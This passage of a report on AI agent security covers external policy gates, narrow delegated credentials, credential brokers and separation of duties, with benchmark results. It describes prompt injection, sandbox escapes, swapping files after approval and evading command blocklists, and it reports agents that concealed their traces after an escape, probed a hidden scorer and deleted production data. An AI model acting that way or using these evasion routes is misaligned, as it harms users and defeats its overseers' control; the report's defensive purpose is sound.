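He derives five requirements from these. Trust separation requires several layers that each enforce their own privilege boundary and check that the agent's intended action matches what someone authorised. Sequential intent inference examines series of actions, because steps that look harmless one by one may add up to something forbidden. Independent containment integrity monitoring keeps the monitoring equipment where the agent cannot observe or modify it. Adversarial audit isolation makes the audit invisible to the agent. Capability envelope enforcement looks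 for statistical departures from the agent's expected behaviour, to catch methods that no rule covers.

Trust separation and independent integrity monitoring largely match two of the three requirements considered here. Examining action sequences addresses the damage an agent can do through many individually permissible calls, a problem that Surapani and colleagues left open. However, both this and the statistical monitoring are forms of behaviour monitoring, so they will produce false alarms and misses, and they cannot replace a firm limit on what the agent may do.

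An invisible audit is harder to justify. Preventing an agent from changing its record is a clear engineering goal, but preventing it from guessing that the record exists is not. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against security that depends on keeping a design secret. Secrecy can also backfire. In the July attack on Hugging Face, much of what the agents did was an attempt to learn about a scorer that OpenAI was not running. It is safer to aim for an audit that remains reliable when the agent knows about it.

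The evidence behind Mitchell's paper also needs some qualification. The guide describes a leading model that escaped from its sandbox in April 2026, took unauthorised actions and concealed changes in a version history. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model, Claude Mythos, to try to escape as part of a controlled exercise. The escape was therefore authorised, but nobody had asked the model to email a researcher outside the exercise or post its method on several public websites. It also tried, on its own initiative, to suppress traces of what it had done. These later actions support the first premise better than the escape does.

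The guide also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which documented 698 cases of AI "scheming" between October 2025 and March 2026. Reported cases grew 4.9-fold, while online discussion of scheming grew 1.7-fold, so greater public interest alone doesn't explain the rise. The comparison doesn't account for the increase in the number of agents in use, so it cannot show that individual agents became more likely to misbehave.

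According to the guide, Mitchell judged three publicly described control systems against his requirements: AEGIS, Microsoft's AGT and NVIDIA's OpenShell. None met all five.

### What separation costs

The premise about overhead is the most likely to fail in a particular case. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) favours keeping authority away from the model but finds that physically separate components add interfaces, delays and new ways to fail. Its worked example needs 27 exchanges between components to answer one question. If each exchange took 20 milliseconds, they would add about half a second. If each succeeded 99.9% of the time and the system did not retry failures, about one question in 37 would go unanswered.

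The same work suggests separating components physically only where they need different credentials, levels of trust, capacity or update schedules. Other components may share a machine if it remains clear who owns them and where the system enforces its rules. At the shop, the maintenance agent and the helper that runs its tests could share a machine, but the policy gate and the log store should be kept off it.

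Audit can also reduce privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts described a paradox in which the records that make an agent accountable may also amount to surveillance. For example, a medical agent must be open to audit, but its audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. The experts' suggestions include restricting who can read incident records and keeping routine data for a shorter time than evidence that a regulator may need.

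The cost of the controls has to be weighed against the harm they prevent. In the shop's example, the gate stops nearly seven unauthorised actions a year. If each would have cost €200, the gate saves less than €1,400 a year, which hardly pays for an engineer's time. At €50,000 each, it saves almost €350,000. An average cost can mislead, because most incidents may be trivial and one may be ruinous.

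Each incident takes more work to resolve when the record is lost. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, and an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments under the trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate, which delays detection. A shop that cannot establish which orders an agent changed has to treat all of them as suspect.

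### Whether a good sandbox would do

A sandbox is a control outside the model, so anyone who relies on one accepts much of the argument. The disagreement is over whether an agent needs more than a sandbox, and an agent that holds no credentials and works on disposable copies of data may not.

Most useful agents hold credentials. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. Sandboxing controls only the first, so CoSAI wants every action tied to a principal, a resource and a condition, as well as a permitted address. For example, a customer-service agent that cancels the wrong order is using a legitimate connection to the order system, which a better sandbox would leave open.

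Sandboxes also tend to share components. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) observes that in the July case, isolation first failed between the sandboxes, through a shared environment. Raftari concludes that containment must not depend on a single proxy or container, and that developers should treat package stores as security boundaries. He also recommends giving agents false credentials in tests unless real ones are essential, so that an agent that escapes has little of value to use.

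### Faults in the outer layer

Controls outside the agent can also fail. A policy gate has to read the agent's requests, so the agent can try to exploit bugs in the gate by sending malformed ones. The gate's administrators can make mistakes or abuse their position. Moving a control into another trust domain changes whom the organisation has to trust, so it is worthwhile only if the new domain deserves more trust than the agent.

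A gate written in ordinary code can be much smaller than a language model, and it doesn't need to interpret every document the agent reads, so engineers can review it in the way Anderson wanted. An attacker who has taken over the agent still needs a second fault to take over the gate. Organisations also have long experience in restricting human administrators, for instance by requiring two people to approve a change. The separation is lost if an administrator uses an agent under her own account to maintain the gate, because an agent can then reach the gate again.

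Jenkins and colleagues ask who watches the watcher, using the example of a household security agent that monitors other devices. A second agent with the same broad access would need a third to supervise it, and so on. The regress becomes manageable if each further check is simpler and has fewer rights than what it checks. For example, a small program that compares the gate's settings with an approved copy needs no access to the shop's orders. People responsible for the system still have to approve that copy and respond to the program's alerts.

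Independence is harder to achieve when the monitor has to be a model. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) argued that the AI producing the output and the AI checking it should be developed independently and kept apart. Otherwise both may make the same mistake. Even separately developed models may miss the same errors if they were trained on similar data.

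The hardest objection is that a capable agent may find a flaw in any layer. The 5% figure for the shop's gate was based on one try per incident. If an agent can make 20 different attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The guide to Mitchell's requirements cites a test of 18 container-escape scenarios by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, in which an attempt cost roughly one dollar. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in some of the scenarios, and newer models are more capable. A gate should therefore suspend an agent after a few refusals instead of evaluating each attempt separately.

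Abdollahi and colleagues design for a sandbox that has already failed. Their Airlock system assumes that the agent can escape and take control of the whole virtual machine in which it works, including the core of its operating system. A second virtual machine holds the policy, the credentials and the audit service. They set out what should survive further failures:

- If the agent finds another route to the network, it still has none of the user's credentials.
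- If the second machine falls, the organisation loses enforcement, the protection of its credentials and the ability to trust later records. The audit log up to that moment should remain intact.

Such layers reduce the damage from a flaw but do not guarantee that an agent will never find one. Airlock's assumptions also show a risk in putting access control, integrity monitoring and audit in one outer domain, because a single compromise then affects all three. The premises show that these functions should be separate from the agent. They give a weaker reason to separate the functions from one another, and its strength depends on how likely the outer domain is to be compromised.

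### Who holds the position

Security engineers Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control," as Help Net Security reports. In their view, the most critical pattern for agent security is to refuse every tool call that a policy does not expressly allow. They would also keep backups where the agent's credentials cannot reach them. AWS sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The academic paper *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) takes a similar view, treating the model as an untrusted component that proposes actions while a small trusted base decides which ones to permit.

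Governments have adopted much of this argument. On 1 May 2026, CISA, the United States' civilian cyber security agency, released joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). Its recommendations relate to separated access rights, independent integrity monitoring and isolated audit.

| Requirement | What the agencies recommend |
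|---|---|
| Separated access rights | A distinct identity and minimum privileges for each agent; separate roles for planning, reading and acting; a central policy decision on each request; no agent may change its own privileges |
| Integrity monitoring | Logs of identity and privilege changes, with regular audits for drift and misconfiguration; cryptographic proof that agents run unmodified code; regular tests of whether agents can bypass safeguards |
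| Isolated audit | No write access to logs for agents; human review of any request to delete audit records; several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs |

The recommendations on integrity are the least specific. They cover identities, privileges and the agent's own code, but give little guidance on who should check the policy gate and the monitors. The agencies also present dozens of measures without ranking them, which leaves a small organisation to work out where to start.

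The agencies recommend adversarial training, explicit prohibitions in the agent's instructions and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, so they don't share the view that the model is never a control. The two approaches are compatible if training and prompts reduce the number of unauthorised attempts while external controls reduce the share that succeed. In the shop's example, halving either would halve the expected harm.

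Doubts about the position mostly concern its cost and how much it can achieve. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* accepts the principle but would separate fewer components. ElBendary accepts that deterministic checks leave harmful content to less reliable methods. The agencies themselves say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, even with all these measures available.

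That restriction is hard to apply because the risk depends on the agent's access as well as its task. Under the shop's careless set-up, an agent repairing a failed checkout test could read the payment provider's key, even though the repair sounds like low-risk work.

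## Separate identities and narrow credentials for agents

The maintenance agent could read the payment provider's key because it ran under accounts with far more rights than a checkout repair needs. To prevent this, the shop can give each agent its own identity and a credential that covers only its current task. These measures limit what an agent can do alone. Separated access rights also require a second party to decide on consequential actions.

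Sandboxing controls where code runs, and authentication establishes who is calling. Neither determines whether the caller may perform a specific operation on a specific record for a specific person. Permission for one step also does not carry over to the next. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that an agent with access to a document does not necessarily have authority to transmit it.

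### Whose account the agent uses

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses the user's account. Security researchers call this ambient authority, because a program can use every right available to it without requesting any of them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes ambient authority in skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts. On many systems, a skill inherits all the rights of the program that runs it, including access to passwords in configuration files. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that even a cooperative agent can go beyond its assignment "because the credential allows it".

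When an agent uses a person's account, the log also can't show which of them acted. At the hosting company Railway, a customer's agent found a stored access token and used it to delete a production database. The token did not distinguish the agent from its user. According to Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, the company's system carried out the request just as it would a typed command or an automated build.

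A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, so the log at least shows that a machine acted. But the account needs enough rights for every task anyone may give the agent, and those rights stay the same no matter who asks. A trainee who is not allowed to release code could ask the agent to do it, and the log would show only the agent's name.

The third arrangement gives the agent its own identity and has it act on behalf of a named user.

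| Arrangement | What the agent may do | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed user account | Everything the user may do | The user's name, with no sign of an agent |
| Service account | Everything that any of its tasks needs, for whoever asks | The account's name, but not the person behind the request; if several agents share the account, not which agent |
| Own identity, acting for a named user | Only what the user, the agent and the task all allow | The user, the agent and the task |

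Surapani and colleagues want organisations to record each agent identity's operator, tools, authoriser and period of validity, and to review the record whenever the agent's tools change. An agent approved for reading a calendar poses a different risk once someone adds email, even if its code is unchanged. If registration is too laborious, staff will run unregistered agents on shared keys, and the inventory will omit those agents.

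### Calculating what an agent may do

The agent's effective rights are those that appear in all three of these sets:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task scope

The symbol ∩ stands for the elements that sets have in common. Suppose the shop counts each operation on each resource as one right. The engineer can read 12 repositories, while the maintenance agent's role covers 20, and nine appear on both lists. The full count might look like this:

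| Right | Engineer | Agent | In both | Task scope | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a repository | 12 | 20 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Write to a repository | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Run a test suite | 12 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Release a service | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Read a secret | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **71** | **49** | **24** | **6** | **5** |

The agent would have 71 rights with the engineer's account and 49 with a service account, but under the rule it has five. The task scope included a test key for the payment system, but the agent does not get it because its role covers no secrets. The user's rights also matter in the calculation, because the agent's role includes 11 repositories that this engineer cannot read, and a plain service account would give her access to them.

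The agent then starts a helper to run the tests. The helper's own role lets it read all 20 repositories and run all 20 test suites, which makes 40 rights. Three of these are also among the agent's five. The helper's task requires only two, reading the checkout code and running the checkout tests, so it gets only those. If someone has planted an instruction in a test file, it can make the helper misuse two rights rather than 71. The count is only a rough guide to risk, since one right to read the payment key is more dangerous than ten to read documentation.

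Attenuation requires each delegated scope to be a subset of the one before it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes this exact. A scope has four parts: the permitted resources *R*, the permitted types of action *A*, the permitted classes of data *D*, and the forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope is

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

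The first three parts can only shrink. The list of prohibitions is the union (∪) of both lists, so it can only grow. Software outside the model does the calculation. A helper also inherits the running total of risk that its parent has used up.

Listing resources and actions separately can grant more access than intended. The maintenance agent is meant to read two repositories, the checkout code and a shared test library, but write only to the first. If *R* contains both repositories and *A* contains both reading and writing, the scope also permits writing to the test library. To prevent this, the shop would need the optional table in Muruaga's scheme, which lists the resources each type of action applies to.

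The subset rule also assumes that a computer can tell which of two scopes is narrower. This is easy when the scopes are lists of repositories, but hard when they are described in words. For example, it is unclear whether permission to "correct product texts" is narrower than permission to "edit the shop's pages". *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a formal model of delegation to agents, acknowledges that the answer depends on the field and that its model does not supply a general one.

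In practice, nobody knows the right task scope at the start. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may discover which resource it needs only after seeing intermediate results, so the first grant has to allow useful exploration and still limit what can follow. The shop could give the agent broad rights to read code but only one right to write. If the fault turns out to be in the tax library, the agent requests one more right, and the shop's systems decide on that request separately.

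### Delegated tokens, step by step

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program act for a user without giving it her password. Its token exchange extension suits agents because the resulting token can name both the user and the agent acting for her. In the shop, it would work as follows.

1. The engineer logs in. The shop's authorisation server, which issues all access tokens, gives her session a token that identifies her.
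2. The platform that runs the agent provides it with a workload identity, a credential that proves which program is running. This opens none of the shop's systems by itself.
3. The harness sends both credentials to the authorisation server and requests access to the code repository with a stated scope.
4. The server checks that this agent may act for this engineer, works out the permitted scope and issues a new token. It names the engineer as the subject and the agent as the actor, works only at the repository, and expires after ten minutes.
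5. The repository checks the server's signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the scope. It then saves the code and logs both names.
6. To delegate the tests, the agent exchanges its token for another. The new one names the helper as the actor and keeps the maintenance agent's name in the chain behind it.

The workload identity solves what Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox, in which an agent needs a credential to obtain its first credential. This identity must give almost no access on its own, or it becomes the all-access credential that the shop wanted to avoid.

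With token exchange, the shop must do the narrowing in step 4 itself. Muruaga explains that the standard can record a chain of actors and restrict who may act for whom, but does not calculate a smaller scope at each stage. The recorded chain is useful in an investigation, but it does not limit what the helper can do.

The scopes are often crude. A typical one, *files.read*, doesn't specify which files may be read, for what purpose, or who may receive the contents. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry these details, but the service that receives the token has to enforce them. Macaroons, an alternative, are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. The maintenance agent could use one to limit the helper to a single test suite without going back to the server, though the test runner would also have to understand the restriction.

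Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If the shop replaces a key every 90 days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. With a ten-minute token, the average is five minutes. But software can do a lot in that time, and an attacker who still controls the agent can request the next token. Expiry is also a poor substitute for cancellation, because a token may remain valid after the repair is finished or abandoned, and a helper may carry on after its parent has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such leftover helpers as a separate risk and recommends that a signal to stop the parent also reach everything the parent started.

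### A broker that adds the secret

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the shop's credentials where the agent cannot reach them. The agent prepares a request to the repository without the credential, and the request leaves the sandbox and goes to the broker. The broker checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. The repository's answer comes back the same way, so the credential never enters the agent's memory, files or transcript.

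Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker of this kind from inside the sandbox. A request to the code-hosting site GitHub succeeded, although the program that sent it contained no credential. They then looked for the credential in the program's environment, in 12 common storage places, and in the replies from three websites that return whatever they receive, and did not find it. All 16 checks had the expected result. The researchers work for Corvic, which makes the broker, and they describe the study as small. They did not test requests that a website redirects elsewhere, which is an obvious way to mislead a broker about the destination.

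Their assessment of the remaining risks is more informative than the perfect score. On their own scale, which runs to 25, the broker reduces the risk of secrets being pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk of a connection with excessive rights only from 20 to 15. As long as the broker forwards its requests, an agent that can't see the administrator's password can still delete everything the administrator can.

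The protection a broker gives therefore depends on how much it lets the agent decide. An employee of the security company Sophos, writing in SC Media, warns that an agent which composes the whole web request can direct a general-purpose broker to an attacker's address, and the broker will deliver the secret there. Tying each credential to one address, as Corvic does, prevents the simple form of this attack. The Sophos employee would go further and let the agent choose only from fixed operations, such as listing firewall rules, while the broker writes the request itself. He found no single project that fully provides this. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that takes a middle course, with a broker that allows only listed destinations and limits the number and size of requests. An audit there had found keys scattered across the agents' settings files, some of which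 any user of the machine could read.

These designs leave a thief with very different things. The numbers of rights in the table come from the shop's example.

| What the attacker gets hold of | What it opens | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's session or a key with all her rights | All 71 rights, from any computer that can reach the shop's systems | Until the session ends or someone cancels the key |
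| The agent's service account key | All 49 rights, for any purpose | Until someone replaces the key |
| A delegated token for the repository | Three rights: reading two repositories and writing to one | At most ten minutes |
| The same token, bound to a private key | Nothing without the private key | At most ten minutes |
| The agent itself, behind a broker | Whatever the broker will forward | While the attacker controls the agent |

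### The git gateway in Terok

A broker lets the agent use a credential without seeing it, but for some work the agent doesn't need a credential at all. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes open-source software, from two German research institutes, that lets coding agents work without constant supervision. Git is the system that most programmers use to keep and exchange versions of their code.

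Before an agent starts, Terok copies the project's main repository into a new one, called the gateway, on the user's machine but outside the agent's container. The agent treats the gateway as the real repository and can create branches, merge code or rewrite history there. The user then inspects the result and decides what to forward to the main repository. The credential for the main repository stays in a vault outside the container, and no command available to the agent can cause it to be used. With this setup, an agent at the online shop that deleted every branch would have damaged only the copy.

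A container alone proved insufficient, contrary to what Vyskočil and colleagues had first assumed. This was partly because the agent's harness has to present a key to the language model's provider, and a manipulated agent might send that key to an outsider. The key therefore has to stay hidden from the harness, so Terok, like any other broker, adds it to outgoing requests.

The gateway takes up some of the user's time because she has to review the finished work. The paper acknowledges that this review is not trivial, especially if an agent tries to hide something. Issues and change requests do not yet pass through the gateway, so an agent that needs them must get access some other way. The design also relies on the container to confine the agent. The paper reports no tests of Terok under attack, so the case for it is based on its structure.

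### Harmless permissions that combine

Two permissions that are reasonable separately can be unsafe together. An agent that can read confidential documents and email customers can send those documents to people who shouldn't see them. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, where someone can work out a protected fact from several innocent queries. Agents make the problem worse because people want them to combine sources. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts can infer relationships that no single source reveals.

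Muruaga addresses this with the list of forbidden combinations, *X*. A gate outside the model records which types of action have occurred in a session and blocks any that would complete a forbidden pair. If every harmful outcome requires at least one pair on the list, and the gate decides on one request at a time, then no series of permitted actions can produce a harmful outcome. This follows because the first action of a pair is already on record when the second is requested, so the gate blocks the second.

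To keep the list of forbidden pairs manageable, Muruaga groups tools by type of action. A simulated office with 32 tools has 496 possible pairs of tools. Grouping the tools into eight types reduces this to 28 pairs of types, and the policy forbids seven of them. Longer lists cover indirect routes, such as an agent reading a document, saving it under another name and then sending the copy.

Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. To imitate a model that an attacker fully controls, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Between 75 and 100% of attempts to send out data or money succeeded without the gate, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with it. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gate blocked all 544 attempts to steal data.

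These results depend heavily on the list. When Muruaga removed one pair from it, 39.9% of the InjecAgent thefts succeeded. Even with the full list, harm that takes only one permitted action got through in 60.4% of cases. An attacker can also get past the gate by spreading an attack over two sessions, because the gate's memory covers only one.

It also isn't clear that the memory was necessary for the AgentDojo result. Progent, an earlier system that checks each call against a policy on tools and their arguments, also blocked every attack in Muruaga's comparison and left agents about equally useful. A carefully written policy on individual calls may be enough to stop the attacks in current benchmarks. Neither method does much to prevent unwanted inferences from data the agent is allowed to read, since both restrict the agent's actions and not what the model can infer.

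The gate also interfered with legitimate work. Agents' task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower when the gate applied every rule strictly, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions.

### Whose record, and which copy

A permission often specifies an operation but not whose data it applies to. In August 2026, Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* relayed a report that an Australian's agent had removed a stranger from a waiting list. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the booking software did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking.

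Suppose the shop has 50,000 open orders, and one customer placed two of them. A "cancel orders" scope covers all 50,000, so effective rights have to be calculated order by order to limit the customer's agent to those two. Only the order system records who owns each order, so it has to make this check. A delegated token makes the check possible because it carries the customer's name, which a service account lacks however few operations it allows. If the order system doesn't check the name, the shop can have its broker fill in the customer number so that the agent never chooses it.

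Backups raise a similar problem, because one credential may reach both the data and the means of restoring them. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the token in the Railway case was created to manage web domains but had authority over Railway's whole interface, and that deleting the storage volume also deleted the backups kept in it. The customer, PocketOS, later got its data back. A token's scope depends on what the service enforces, regardless of what the token's creator intended.

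The shop can test for this by listing everything each credential can destroy and checking whether the shop could recover from what remains. If it could not, narrowing the credential's scope is a weak remedy because someone may widen it again, so it is better to keep the backups under a separate account that no agent's credential can open. Delayed deletion also helps. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway now keeps data deleted through its programming interface for 48 hours, as it already did for data deleted on its website.

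### Delegation across organisations

Inside the shop, one authorisation server can calculate the intersection of the engineer's rights, the agent's role and the task, because it has all three. No single party can do this when the shop's customer-service agent asks a courier's agent to change a delivery address. The shop knows which parcel the customer owns, while the courier knows what its own agent may do, and the courier's system may offer only a general permission to "manage shipments".

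Surapani and colleagues list what the two companies would have to settle. The courier must decide whose statements about the shop's agent to believe, and how much of the chain behind a request it needs to see, since the names in it may be private. Someone must translate "change this one address" into the courier's permissions. The companies also need a way to pass on cancellations and a rule about who pays when the chain causes harm. Portable digital credentials could carry some of these facts, but the arrangements for trusting their issuers and withdrawing them are immature.

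Until such arrangements exist, each company can safely enforce only its own part. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a fresh check at every privileged action, particularly after a delay or a handover, and warns against treating another agent's output as proof of authorisation. The courier would therefore confirm that the shop may redirect this parcel, even if the shop's agent says the customer has agreed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also proposes cancelling active tokens along the entire chain if one agent starts behaving suspiciously. Cancellation is only as fast as the slowest participant. If the courier accepts a token for an hour without checking back, its agent can continue for up to an hour after the shop withdraws permission.

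### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate externally. An attacker can use prompt injection to make such an agent send them the private data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls this weakness structural because better prompts alone cannot fully remove it.

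The Agents Rule of Two turns this into a design rule. As SC Media states it, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. The third covers more than communication. If an agent does the first two and can delete orders but not send messages, it passes Willison's test because it can't leak data, but it still breaks the Rule of Two.

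*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) shows how an organisation can enforce such a rule without relying on the model. In its example company, no agent may hold rights both to read the database and to send external email or web requests. If an agent's proposed rights include both, a filter removes the external one before the agent starts. The paper overstates the risk when it calls an agent with all three properties "unconditionally exploitable". In a public test of 272,000 attacks, cited by Muruaga, planted instructions succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Even at 0.5%, 100 independent attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success.

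The shop's maintenance agent has all three properties, since it reads bug reports that customers may have written, works on private code and releases new versions. Each way of complying with the rule removes something useful:

- Without untrusted content, an engineer has to read every bug report and restate it for the agent.
- Without private data, the agent cannot see the code that it should repair.
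- Without outside effects, it can only prepare a repair. This is roughly the position of an agent behind Terok's gateway, and for coding it is probably the cheapest choice.

Outside communication is also harder to remove than it appears, because the address of any web page an agent fetches can contain private data, which whoever runs the site will receive.

How much the rule restricts an agent depends on the task. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) divides web tasks into those that need untrusted content and those that do not. Filtering a shop's catalogue for pink shirts doesn't require such content, but summarising customer reviews does. When a task needs untrusted content, the proposed system hides it from the agent and lets the agent ask a separate model about it. That model may reply only in a fixed form, such as a number. This prevents instructions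 planted in a review from reaching the agent, but a dishonest review can still produce a wrong number.

The Sophos author doubts that most organisations will accept the rule, since an agent that reads a user's data, understands outside information and acts on both is exactly what they want to buy. He says over-constrained pilot projects have failed for this reason. He also concedes that the best-known attacks are still demonstrations by researchers, although he cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious instructions on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. A company may reasonably decide that an agent needs all three properties, but it should then at least require separate approval for actions that send data out or make permanent changes.

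## Dividing proposal, approval and execution

A separate approval protects the shop only if the agent proposing an action cannot approve it or change it afterwards. This requirement follows from separation of duties, an older rule that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system that applies the rule to agents and measured how much its main parts contributed.

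### Four roles in one deployment

Jing divides the work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The shop could assign the roles as follows.

| Role | In the shop | What it may do | What it must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The maintenance agent | Propose a release | Approve or carry out a release |
| Policy gate | A small program under its own account | Allow, refuse or refer a proposal | Propose or carry out a release |
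| Executor | The program that holds the deployment credential | Release a build that has a valid approval | Release anything else, create approvals |
| Auditor | A program that reads the records on a schedule | Report gaps and unresolved cases | Approve, release or edit records |

Suppose the agent has repaired the checkout code, a colleague has accepted the change, and build 412 is ready for the live site.

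1. The agent proposes the release. It fills in a structured form with an operation from a fixed list, the exact target and the build number, and puts the build in a staging folder.
2. The policy gate checks the form against its rules. It also computes a digest of the build, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The shop's rules reserve live releases for a person, so the gate refers the proposal to a colleague and refuses it if nobody answers in time.
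3. The colleague approves. The gate issues an approval that contains the digest, the target and an expiry time.
4. The executor computes the digest again. If it matches, the executor marks the approval as used and releases the build with a credential that the agent never sees.
5. The auditor later looks for releases without an approval and approvals without a recorded outcome, and reports both to the shop's staff. This depends on complete records, and Jing's first version lost some when several programs wrote at once.

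The executor must be the only route to the live site. Under the shop's careless set-up, the agent could release any version directly, which would have let it bypass the gate. The agent must also be unable to edit the gate or its rules. Jing's implementation, with 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, is small enough for engineers to examine closely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

The structured form matters because a gate that reads shell commands has to recognise every way of writing a forbidden one. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public repositories. Depending on the type of evasion, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be evaded. A coding agent still needs a shell for much of its work, so the shop could let it run commands freely on a disposable copy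 of the code and accept only structured forms for anything that affects live systems.

### Binding an approval to the exact bytes

If the approval only states that build 412 may go live, the agent can put a different file under that name between the colleague's decision and the release. The shop then runs a program the colleague never approved, and the log still looks correct. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The second digest closes it, because the executor rejects a file that has changed since the gate examined it.

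Jing's first implementation had this flaw. It checked whether the proposal had changed but not whether the staged file had. In an end-to-end test with seven altered files, two ran and deleted a decoy file. None ran after Jing added the file check. The check raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3% across all 31 test cases that involved changes after approval or misuse of an approval.

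An approval also has to expire on first use. Otherwise the agent could release build 412 again a week later, after the shop had withdrawn it because of a fault. One version of Jing's system did not enforce single use and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse approvals. Enforcing it raised this to 100%. Jing has the executor record the use, because a separate program might fail and leave the approval valid.

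A digest of one file sometimes covers too little. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, describes a system for confining coding agents and reports two approval flaws in it. In one, a reviewer approved reading a harmless file, but the approval was tied to a name that could later refer to a file of passwords. In the other, a reviewer approved saving a set of code changes, and the approval still worked after the agent added more. Commey now ties each approval to the actual file or the state of the repository. Similarly, the shop's approval would have to cover the build's settings and any package that the release script downloads, since a digest of the script alone doesn't guarantee that the downloaded packages stay the same.

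Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European rules require the code confirming a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, and that any change to either invalidates the code. They then tested whether approval functions in software for building agents similarly tie each approval to a specific action. Of the eight functions where they could measure this, three passed, one passed in part, and four let the action change after approval.

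### Testing the roles on 313 cases

Jing's benchmark consists of 313 cases:

- 54 are normal tasks.
- 74 are openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files.
- 122 are dangerous operations in a disguised form.
- 31 are attacks on the approval, such as changing a file after someone has approved it.
- 32 test what happens when part of the system is broken, for example when the policy file is missing.

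Jing ran eight variants of the system, from direct execution to the full design. The main measure is the share of disguised operations that got through. It leaves out five that could not have run on any system, so the total is 117. These are the five variants that Jing's main comparison rests on:

| Variant | Attacks that got through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 | 98.3% |
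| Gate that checks the command text | 51 of 117 | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| Full architecture with a file check before execution | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% |

The file check makes no difference here because it guards against changes after approval, which these 117 cases don't involve. A variant that accepted only structured forms let through 22.2%, but just 18 of the attacks could be written that way, so the figure is not comparable with the others.

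The variant with the sandbox wrongly denied six of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because the two had different lists of folders where the agent could write. An organisation could avoid some of these denials by generating both lists from one policy.

The sandboxed variant, however, wrongly allowed 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations, a false-allow rate of 23.0%. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, it failed safely, by refusing to proceed, in 87.5% of cases. Running the tests also revealed four programming errors that reviewing the design had not. One of them made the system look safer than it was, because a crash in the gate was recorded as a refusal.

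Jing also tested whether a prompt could replace the gate, instructing three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 of the cases five times. Of the 2,250 attempted calls, 2,249 completed and 2,164 gave a readable decision. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 decisions) and 94.7% of the disguised ones. Even with randomness set to its minimum, all five answers to the same case agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

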